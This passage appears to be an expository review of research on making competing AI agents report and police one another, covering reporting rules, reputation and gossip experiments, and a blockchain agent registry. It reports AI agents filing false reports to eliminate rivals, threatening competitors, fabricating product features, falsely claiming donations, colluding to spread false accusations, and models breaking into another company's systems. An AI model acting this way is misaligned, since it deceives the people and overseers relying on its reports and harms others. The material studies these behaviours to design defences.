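The berry experiment is weak evidence that AI agents trained to enforce simple rules, such as those on citation format, would also enforce standards of careful reading. The skill that carried over between the taboos was chasing and hitting a marked agent, which is the same for every offence. The agents never had to recognise an offence themselves, because the environment marked every offender correctly. Careless reading is hard to recognise, and if other agents did the marking, a 15-point profit for each punishment would be a reason to make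 false accusations.

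## Letting competing agents report each other's violations

An operator can ask agents only to report misconduct and impose the penalties itself, so it doesn't have to reward agents for punishing each other. It can also check a report before acting on it. But an agent still has a reason to lie about a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, measured how often language models lie in this position and compared five rules for handling their reports.

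### Three competitions

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds. In each round, every agent did its job and could report any other agent, giving a reason. A penalized agent was removed and earned no rewards for the rest of the run.

In the marketing simulation, groups of 16, 32 or 64 agents wrote posts to promote a product. A small OpenAI model played 64 users, who each voted for a favourite post, and each agent was rewarded according to the votes it received. The rules came from Meta's advertising policies and banned deceptive claims, among other things.

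In the chatbot simulation, the agents competed in pairs, with both answering the same request. Five simulated users picked the better answer, and the winner earned a point. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, covered harmful content, privacy and accuracy.

In the third simulation, 4 to 20 agents fished the same lake. It started with 3,000 fish, and each agent could take up to 100 per round. The P fish left after a harvest then grew in number by

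0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000).

The stock grows fastest when 1,500 fish are left, adding 225 per round. Sixteen agents could therefore each take 14 fish per round indefinitely, but if they each took 100, the stock would collapse at the second harvest. The rules required agents to fish sustainably and report their catches honestly.

Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. The first was to fine-tune a model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

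The second way was to prompt a reasoning version of the same model. One prompt told it to win at all costs but did not mention reporting. Another hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and the most explicit told it to use the report tool for this. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

### False reports

The simplest rule, Naive, removed any agent that was reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents did. The rule then removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

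Some bad agents stated their motive for reporting. One marketing agent decided to report a rival because the rival's post about a speaker might draw customers away from the agent's own product. A few threatened competitors or asked other agents to help report someone. Fine-tuned versions of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports in these two simulations.

The marketing result is better evidence than the chatbot result that the agents found this tactic by themselves. The chatbot agents rarely reported anyone in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to every later round. It told the agents to consider how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a rule they should report. Mentioning both together may have suggested the tactic. The good agents received the same reminder and seldom abused the system, so the training still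 made a difference.

In the fishery, by contrast, the fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent can gain votes from the removal of any rival, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from removing the rival that most clearly breaks the rules. A rival that takes 100 fish uses up almost half of what the stock can replace in its best round, whereas one that takes 14 does little harm.

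True offenders were also easier to find in the fishery, which could explain part of the difference. Every fishery agent could see what the others had caught, while marketing agents saw only the most popular posts and chatbots saw only their last opponent's answer. But offenders don't seem to have been more common in the fishery. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt checked, their grader flagged about 55% of agents in both the fishery and the chatbot simulation.

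Self-interest did not keep the prompted agents honest. In the fishery, even agents told only to win filed so many false reports that the Naive rule removed most agents within three rounds.

### Checking reports and punishing mistakes

The second rule, Checked, sends each report to a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. This verifier reads the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of visible actions and the reporter's reason. It answers 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation, and only a 1 leads to removal. The operator pays for every check, and an agent whose false report fails faces no penalty and can file another in the next round.

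Backfire, the third rule, removes the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. This stops repeated false reports, but it also removes agents that make honest mistakes and agents whose accurate reports are wrongly rejected. If the verifier wrongly rejects a fifth of accurate reports, an honest agent that files five of them has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of removal, while an agent that ignores every violation runs no such risk.

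A reporter that understood this would have good reason to stay silent, but the simulations barely test that response. The shared instructions contain a warning that a report may get its target banned, but none about the danger to the reporter. Agents also never learn whose reports failed, and could at most guess from the list of banned agents. Backfire therefore worked mainly by removing false reporters and had little chance to deter them.

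### Scoring the reporters

The last two rules give every reporter a reliability score. RepVote calculates it as

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier accepted and f the number it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so a new agent starts with a score of 2/3, as if it already had two accepted reports and one rejected.

When an agent reports another, the operator adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the verifier checks the target, the reporters' scores change, and the total returns to zero. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, that agent's score falls to 1/2, so it has to report the target again or have another agent report it too.

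An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. Two accepted reports make up for one rejected report, so an agent can keep its starting score while a third of its reports are false. A heavier penalty makes this harder. If each rejected report counts k times, the score becomes

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + kf).

EscRepVote, the fifth rule, also raises the penalty each time. The first rejected report counts k times, the second 2k, the third 3k, and so on:

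ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

When k is 3, as in the main experiments, a reporter with four accepted and four rejected reports scores 6/11 under RepVote, 6/19 with the fixed heavier penalty and 6/37 under EscRepVote.

| How rejected reports count | Score | Reports at this score needed for a check | Accepted reports needed to make up for four rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once each (RepVote) | 0.55 | 2 | 8 |
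| Three times each | 0.32 | 3 | 24 |
| 3, 6, 9, then 12 times (EscRepVote) | 0.16 | 5 | 60 |

An agent filing 300 reports could make 100 of them false under RepVote without ending below its starting score. It could make 42 false with the fixed heavier penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

The same arithmetic eventually lowers honest agents' scores too. Ye and Steinhardt prove that, under EscRepVote, the score of any agent with a steady share of rejected reports falls towards zero, however small that share is. If the verifier rejects 5% of a diligent agent's reports, the agent's score is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Under RepVote, it would be about 0.95. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter much, but a permanent service would have to stop counting old rejections, which would also help dishonest reporters recover their scores.

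### Which rule worked best

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breaking agents removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the 15 rounds. They measured the area under the curve (AUC) and divided it by the area that random removals would have produced over the same range to get a normalized AUC. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

Suppose a rule removes agents at a steady rate until 60% of the rule-breakers and 30% of the compliant agents are gone. The area under its curve is ½ × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09. Random removal would give ½ × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, so the rule scores 0.09 / 0.045 = 2.

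| Setting | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
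| Chatbots | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

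EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions and missed second place in the other by 0.01. Backfire did best in five conditions, all with agents that had been given a hint or an instruction to abuse reports. Those agents filed so many false reports that removing false reporters removed most of the worst offenders. But Backfire also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72, against the fine-tuned chatbots. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it will face should probably choose EscRepVote.

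Ye and Steinhardt write that Checked beat Naive in all 12 conditions, but their table shows them tied at 0.92 in the fishery, where the bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse reports. Both rules did slightly worse than chance there, so this verifier alone was not enough.

EscRepVote also used less computation for checking than Checked did in 8 of the 12 conditions, because reports from unreliable agents trigger fewer checks. The amount it used ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's, and it used more than Checked in three of the four fishery conditions.

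The ranking is less certain than it appears from the 11 out of 12 result. Each score in the table averages eight runs. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with the same settings but four runs per condition, its score was 3.40 instead of 2.76 against fine-tuned marketing agents, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against chatbots told to win. Several of the gaps between rules are smaller than these changes.

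The second set of runs also tested values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the penalty k. A k of 3 was best in six of nine conditions and a k of 1 in none, which Ye and Steinhardt take as evidence that rejected reports need extra weight. But if all four values worked equally well, any given one would have about a 7.5% chance of not being best in any of the nine conditions.

Normalized AUC is also a poor indicator of how many rule-breakers remain. A rule that steadily removed 5% of them and 1% of the compliant agents would score 5, better than EscRepVote did in any condition, while leaving nearly all the misconduct in place. The measure may also understate Backfire's performance in the marketing simulation. The rules there concern only advertisements, so an agent that ran honest ads but lied about its rivals could count as compliant, and removing it would count as an error.

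### Who decides what a violation is

All these scores depend on another language model, GPT-5 mini, which used the agents' private reasoning and actions to label rule-breakers after each run. Ye and Steinhardt compared its labels with those of a stronger and more expensive model, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5 mini missed 20% to 24% of the agents that the stronger model flagged, so the true number of violations may be higher. The comparison can't reveal violations that both models missed.

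Such a grader can recognise a fake customer endorsement fairly easily, but careless reading is harder to detect. Suppose several agents compete to write research summaries, and one reports that a rival gave too much weight to a small trial. The verifier may well be uncertain, and only a score of 1 makes a report valid, so the reporter could lose reliability for reporting a real but subtle fault. Over time the rule would favour agents that report only obvious faults.

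The verifier also reads the reporter's reason, so a dishonest agent can try to persuade it. Two of the prompts told bad agents to make their reports look reasonable, but Ye and Steinhardt did not study attacks on the verifier, which they list as a limitation.

They also treat each agent as simply good or bad for the whole run. But someone can deceive a well-behaved agent into spreading a false accusation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a person posing as an agent's owner told the agent about an invented emergency and accused a third party of serious misconduct. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire mailing list and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A reliability score would lower this agent's influence after the lie was discovered, but would not penalize the person who told the lie.

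### When nobody can check the complaint

Sometimes an operator cannot verify agents' work and has only complaints to go on. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated marketplace where 30 competing AI agents wrote listings for real products. It tested four language models as sellers, and under competitive pressure they invented product features even when instructed to be honest. The marketplace could see how many buyers complained but not which complaints were justified.

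Their rule ignores the level of complaints that an honest seller would expect and penalises only the excess. A seller's rating r runs from 0 to 1, and in each round it loses

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the forgiven level and c sets the overall severity. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with high ratings, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often about the same lie. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6.

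Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. They kept 96% under a standard reputation formula of the same type as RepVote, which counts mistaken complaints along with justified ones. EscRepVote is harsher still because it penalizes each further mistake more heavily. Allowing a small error rate before the penalties begin might therefore protect honest reporters, though nobody has tested the combination.

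Forgiving complaint rates up to 7.5% also lets a seller mislead some buyers without penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and 60% of misled buyers complain. A seller can then mislead about 4.5% of its buyers before it exceeds the limit. If only 8% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead 83% of its buyers. The method therefore fails when buyers can't tell that something is wrong, which is common with advice.

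This marketplace also tests deterrence, which the reporting experiment did not, because sellers could see their ratings and sales fall. These losses alone hardly changed how much they lied. When software also added a note after each fall in a seller's rating, fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The note contained instructions to watch reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them.

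Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. A neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect, so the wording mattered. But they also mention that a version of the note shown every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty. The wording may therefore explain most of the effect, and the penalty may mainly have determined when sellers saw the note.

### Why an honest agent would report at all

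Reporting has the same second-order free-rider problem as costly punishment, although in these simulations an agent loses almost nothing by reporting. Ye and Steinhardt avoided the problem by telling all the agents that they were responsible for reporting violations, but the chatbots in the early trials still missed obvious violations until they got the extra reminder.

Agents outside such experiments have reported even less. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) covered a new hotline that encourages AI agents to report each other. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* describes two such hotlines. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, created one for agents whose internet access only lets them fetch pages. The agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests. The other hotline accepts reports from both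 humans and agents.

A lack of reporting channels may not be the main reason agents fail to report violations. In one incident, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. George Ingebretsen, quoted by Cadena 3, said that only about five or six of the thousands of agents involved considered reporting the break-in, and none did. Those agents were working on the same side. Rivals in a market can gain from exposing misconduct, so competition makes true reports more likely as well as false ones.

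An operator could instead pay for reports. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose paying agents for monitoring one another, using scrip, an internal currency that agents also need to use the service. The payments are funded by access fees rather than fines, which may be impossible to collect if an offender can leave and return under a new identity. They show that in some cases this produces perfect monitoring, with no agent breaking the rules in equilibrium. An agent with a score of 0.16 could also escape EscRepVote's penalties by rejoining under a new identity with a score of 2/3.

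Ye and Steinhardt suggest giving small bonuses for reports that the verifier accepts, or requiring each agent to review another agent chosen at random every few rounds. They have tested neither idea. Random assignment would stop an agent from choosing a rival to accuse, though it might still be assigned one. Bonuses, like rewards to auditors for finding violations, would also reward false accusations that the verifier accepted.

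## Gossip and reputation in simulated populations of agents

The reporting rules depend on an operator that checks accusations and removes offenders. People often manage without one because they gossip, and someone with a bad reputation finds it harder to get help or work, even from strangers. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have helped others.

Indirect reciprocity also avoids part of the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing a free-rider in the public goods game costs the punisher tokens, whereas an agent that refuses to help a cheat keeps what it would have spent on helping. But a justified refusal looks like ordinary selfishness to anyone who doesn't know the reason.

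### The donation game

The standard model is the donation game, in which one agent can give up an amount c so that another receives a larger amount b. Partners keep changing, so the recipient can't repay the donor. The donor can gain only if later partners hear what it did.

In a simplified version, an agent in good standing pays c to help somebody in every round and receives b from somebody else. Let δ, the discount factor, again be the weight on the next round relative to this one. An agent that always helps then earns

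(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

An agent that refuses to help keeps the whole of b this round. If everyone finds out and nobody ever helps it again, it earns nothing more. Helping therefore pays when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, δ has to be at least 0.2, so even a very impatient agent should help.

Now suppose that a refusal becomes known only with probability q. Refusing once saves c, and with probability q it costs the agent everything it would have earned from the next round onwards. Helping pays when

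c(1 − δ) ≤ qδ(b − c).

If only one refusal in ten becomes known, the threshold for δ rises from 0.2 to about 0.71.

### Language models that gossip in public

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had groups of nine agents running the same language model play this game, with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and no pair met twice. After each decision, the recipient posted a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent could read the full log of messages. The instructions described the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational and didn't ask them to cooperate.

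The theory predicts no donations without gossip, and none with gossip if the agents know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so agents gain nothing by earning a good reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. When the game has no known end, gossip can sustain giving if δ is at least 0.2.

The table shows how often the donors gave. The games without gossip had no known end and a δ of 0.99.

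| Model | No gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
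| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models followed the theory closely. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time once there was gossip, even when giving could not benefit it, so its behavior is poor evidence that the threat of a bad reputation motivates giving.

These results suggest another explanation for why reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Agents in that experiment got new identifying numbers every round, so they couldn't build reputations. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more to incentives and are not simply less cooperative.

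All the games stopped after 36 rounds, when every pair of the nine agents had met, so the open-ended games differed from the others only in what the agents were told. Their detailed instructions included the discount factor δ and an explanation of how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek still gave every time. But a deployed agent isn't given a discount factor in its instructions, and the firm running it may be the one that cares about next year's customers.

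### Private records and a choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave each agent its own records and let it choose whom to deal with. A record contains a short description of another agent, such as "too self-centered", and a score from −1 to 1. After each encounter, an agent updates its record of its partner and a record of its own standing, then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. An agent that is pleased or annoyed with its partner can also tell a third agent, which updates its own record of that partner and may drop it as a contact. Agents connect only with those they have met, so gossip can end a connection but can't start one.

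The experiment used 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some with selfish personalities and some with public-spirited ones. They played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which one side could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the final rate of cooperation.

| What the agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
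|---|---|---|---|
| Records and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Records only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

(Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without the records, but their table shows this only when gossip was missing too.)

Gossip added little, probably because 20 agents that meet repeatedly soon learn about one another directly. Also, about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and positive gossip doesn't help an agent decide whom to avoid.

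The records made a large difference, but it's unclear why. They let agents drop bad partners, and cooperative agents did form clusters that left the others isolated. But writing about their own reputation after every encounter also reminds agents to protect it. A reminder alone can have a strong effect, as it did when the marketplace sellers became honest after seeing a note about reputation every round, even though lying carried no penalty. Running the simulation with records that don't affect whom agents meet would separate the two explanations.

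### Weaker results in mixed groups

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for reputation in *CoopEval*. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where players gain by being selfish. Under their reputation rule, agents changed partners every round and saw an accurate record of what each new partner had done in the last three rounds. In the scores below, 0% means everyone is selfish and 100% means everyone cooperates fully.

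| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| Record of the partner's past actions | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 23% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Enforceable contracts | 80% |

Raising the chance of another round didn't increase cooperation under the reputation rules and, if anything, lowered it. This contradicts both the theory and the pattern Zhu and colleagues found.

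Two differences between the studies may explain this. Agents in the gossip experiment shared a model, so they were likely to interpret the log similarly. In the mixed groups, 58% of the explanations that agents gave under the reputation rules mentioned uncertainty about the other players. The mixed groups also saw only lists of actions, not written messages. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages in the gossip experiment with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the numbers meant, and some models did worse even then. A real market would contain many different models, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

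### Learning the value of a good name from scratch

Language models pick up ideas about gossip and reputation from human writing. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning could discover reputation-based cooperation without that knowledge. They trained a small neural network from random weights, and its only reward was its payoff in a donation game. It chose how much to give, from 0 to 1, and how to rate others.

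A gift lowers the donor's payoff immediately and can raise it later only through other agents' decisions. The recipient rates the donor, the rating changes the donor's reputation, and a later partner gives more or less because of it. Standard algorithms try an action and measure the total reward that follows. In this game they can't determine which gift produced which part of the reward, and they tend to settle on one fixed response, such as giving nothing.

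Lin and colleagues instead have the learner model how each other agent gives and rates, using only public behaviour. It can then calculate the effect of a gift through each link:

return per unit given = (change in rating per unit given) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in the partner's gift per unit of reputation) × b.

Suppose giving 0.1 more raises the rating by 0.1, the reputation by 0.05 and the next partner's gift by 0.04. With b = 5 and c = 1, the learner loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so it should give more. The full method adds up the effects along every such path, including paths through other agents' reputations.

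In the main test, one of the two other agents gave more when reputations were good, and the second never gave. The learner reached 99% of a full-cooperation benchmark, while the standard algorithms settled on fixed responses. When no pair could meet twice, so that only indirect reciprocity was possible, the learner fell to 79% of the benchmark and began giving everyone the same rating.

A learner can therefore discover that it benefits from a good reputation, at least among agents that already respond to reputation. The other agents followed fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how a population would develop those rules. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues, in which learners didn't come to cooperate until the researchers added either an extra reward or agents with fixed strategies.

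In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained a population of fifteen agents together. Agents that shared opinions of one another cooperated in about 95% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents without reputations learned to defect. But Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent that always defects earns 3 points and has a reputation near −1, for a total of about 2, while one that always cooperates earns 2 points and has a reputation near 1, for a total of about 3. Cooperating would therefore earn more reward even if no partner ever acted on a reputation.

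Wu and Silva's second game is more informative about how far gossip should spread. Ten agents gathered apples and could temporarily knock each other out of the game. Apples stopped growing back in places where agents picked them all. Sharing opinions with the whole population produced the largest but least equal harvests. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation throughout the population suffered repeated attacks and had little chance to recover.

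### When observers disagree

Wu and Silva assumed that gossip is truthful, and Zhu and colleagues' agents all read the same log. Clients who form their own opinions will sometimes be wrong and will disagree about who is reliable. How much harm these errors and disagreements do depends on how clients judge an agent that refuses to help somebody. The table compares three rules for judging such refusals that biologists have studied.

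| What the donor does | Image scoring | Stern Judging | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a recipient in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a recipient in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a recipient in bad standing | Good | Bad | Good |
| Refuses a recipient in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring ignores the recipient's standing, so an agent that refuses to help a known cheat loses its own good reputation. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists found this rule can't keep cooperation stable once agents make mistakes. The other two rules are among the "leading eight", a group of rules that can sustain cooperation despite mistakes. But *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that this result assumes a central authority that gives everyone the same verdict.

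*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) examines what happens without such an authority. Suppose Anna helps somebody, but Ben mistakenly marks her as bad and later refuses to help her. Everyone else still thinks well of Anna, so they mark Ben as bad. One mistake has produced disagreements about two people, even though Ben's opinion of Anna justified his refusal.

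Under Stern Judging, these disagreements build up until half the population thinks well of any given agent, whether it helps others or not, so reputation carries no information. Simple Standing does better because agents are never judged bad for how they treat a recipient in bad standing, so fewer disagreements spread. With a 10% error rate, Simple Standing was stable when the benefit of helping was three times the cost but not when it was 1.1 or 20 times, while a rule that treats everyone as bad was always stable.

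A shared public record would prevent many of these disagreements. It would also spread any mistake to every future client, so it would be more important for agents to have a way to recover from a bad mark.

### When bad work is hard to see

In all the experiments with language models, the agents could see for certain what their partners had done. Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to real commerce, a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying low-quality goods, and buyers posted reviews. With the reasoning version of DeepSeek, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. But the software showed each buyer the seller's quality before the buyer wrote the review, and a client who receives a research summary doesn't get that information.

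The simplified donation game can show how much this matters. Let c be the cost of reading the papers properly and b the fee for a summary. Suppose first that clients always discover skimming, but only k summaries later. An agent that has skimmed once may as well skim until it is caught, so it collects b for k rounds and then nothing. Careful work pays when

δᵏ ≥ c/b.

With the same b and c as before, an agent that writes one summary a month and is found out after a year needs a monthly δ of at least 0.87. Most firms that expect to be in business next year should meet that threshold, provided they can't abandon a bad name before then. Late judgement is therefore a fairly small problem for reputation if the judgement is reliable.

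Unreliable judgement is worse. Let ε be the chance that a careful summary gets the agent condemned, and q the chance that a skimmed one does. Careful work now pays when

c(1 − (1 − ε)δ) ≤ (q − ε)δ(b − c).

If clients condemn 30% of skimmed summaries and no careful ones, δ has to be at least 0.45. If they also condemn 10% of careful ones, it has to be at least 0.59. If they condemn both equally often, no value of δ is enough. Clients who judge summaries by their polish could easily do this, and if skimmed summaries are more polished than careful ones, reputation would reward skimming. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reports a related result: when reputation responds only weakly to behaviour, helping must bring a larger benefit relative to its cost.

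Agents also describe their own work, and a client who can't check it may have little other evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of the donation game in which donors could report on themselves. Two models stayed almost entirely honest and kept giving. Giving fell from 94% to 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% for Kimi-K2 and from 69% to zero for Qwen3-235B, and these models often claimed gifts they hadn't made. The recipients could at least contradict those claims, because they knew whether they had received anything.

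The same knowledge protected the agents against false gossip. Zhu and colleagues added two colluders that never gave, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the pair. Clients who bought summaries from a dishonest supplier couldn't check gossip this way if the summaries seemed fine to them.

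## An open reputation registry for AI agents

The gossiping agents each kept one name. On an open network, one party can create as many names as it likes, which weakens reputation. A supplier with a bad record can start again under a new name. A supplier can also use extra accounts that pose as independent people to praise itself or attack its rivals. Computer scientists call these accounts Sybil identities.

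A large public test of both problems began on 29 January 2026, when ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain. It is a standard for a public registry where AI agents can advertise themselves and collect reviews. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people used it on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026.

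### What the registries record

ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which belongs to the agent's owner. The token should point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the web addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's reviews go with it.

The reputation registry stores the reviews. Each review contains a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, such as "uptime" or "quality". It can also link to a longer file of evidence, such as proof that the reviewer paid.

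The validation registry records independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a job, and the validator posts a verdict. The validator might rerun the job, or check a cryptographic proof or a hardware certificate that a particular program produced the output. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the three blockchains by 13 May, and it is unclear whether anyone has deployed one since.

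Most of these checks concern how the output was produced. They could show that a provider ran the strong model it charged for, but not that a research summary is any good. Ethereum's description of the standard gives medical diagnosis as an example of a high-stakes task that needs more security than ordering a pizza, but proving that a certain model wrote a diagnosis doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct.

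The rules on who may review an agent became looser before the launch. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorised the client to review it. The live version dropped this step. Any account can now review an agent without having used or paid it, unless the account belongs to the agent's owner or an operator the owner has authorised. The old rule would have kept out hostile rivals, but an agent could still have authorised its own Sybil accounts.

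### How to read a score

The registry has no official score. A client's software chooses which reviewers and labels to count, and the registry returns the average. CryptoSlate reports a warning in the specification that an unfiltered average is vulnerable to Sybils, which is why the software has to name the reviewers. But it can meet that requirement by naming all of them, and a client who wants to be more selective needs a way to tell which reviewers to trust. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues write that this layer does not yet exist.

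The average is also very fragile, because a review can contain almost any number. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and some on Base enter an agent's revenue in dollars. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to any target t. The number it needs is

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

Suppose nine clients have given a research agent an average score of 60. A tenth review of 10 × 90 − 9 × 60 = 360 raises the average to 90. The most reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a review of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. An honest client's score of 0 would lower it only to 99.8. An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have prevented these extreme scores.

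### The first three and a half months

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

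Most of the registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but few listed a service, and about 49,000 registrations used the same stock description of a trading agent. The second row of the table may still overstate the number of working agents, because it counts services that the files declare, whether or not they do useful work.

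Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that the first 10,000 agents registered within eight hours and belonged to just 394 wallets. Only 72 of these agents had a description that software could retrieve and read. Some bulk registration is innocent, since a platform may register identities for its users. One account on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

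*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October. Given the earlier figures, that number is a poor guide to how many agents are for hire.

The reviews are also odd because about 41% of the reviewed agents on Base had no registration file, so a client could not have found their services through the registry.

### Finding the Sybils

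A new wallet needs a little cryptocurrency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds and grouped the reviewers whose money led back to the same account. If A funded B and B funded C, B and C both belong to A's group. They also merged groups on different blockchains when the same account had funded both. Every reviewer in such a group counts as a suspected Sybil.

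| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
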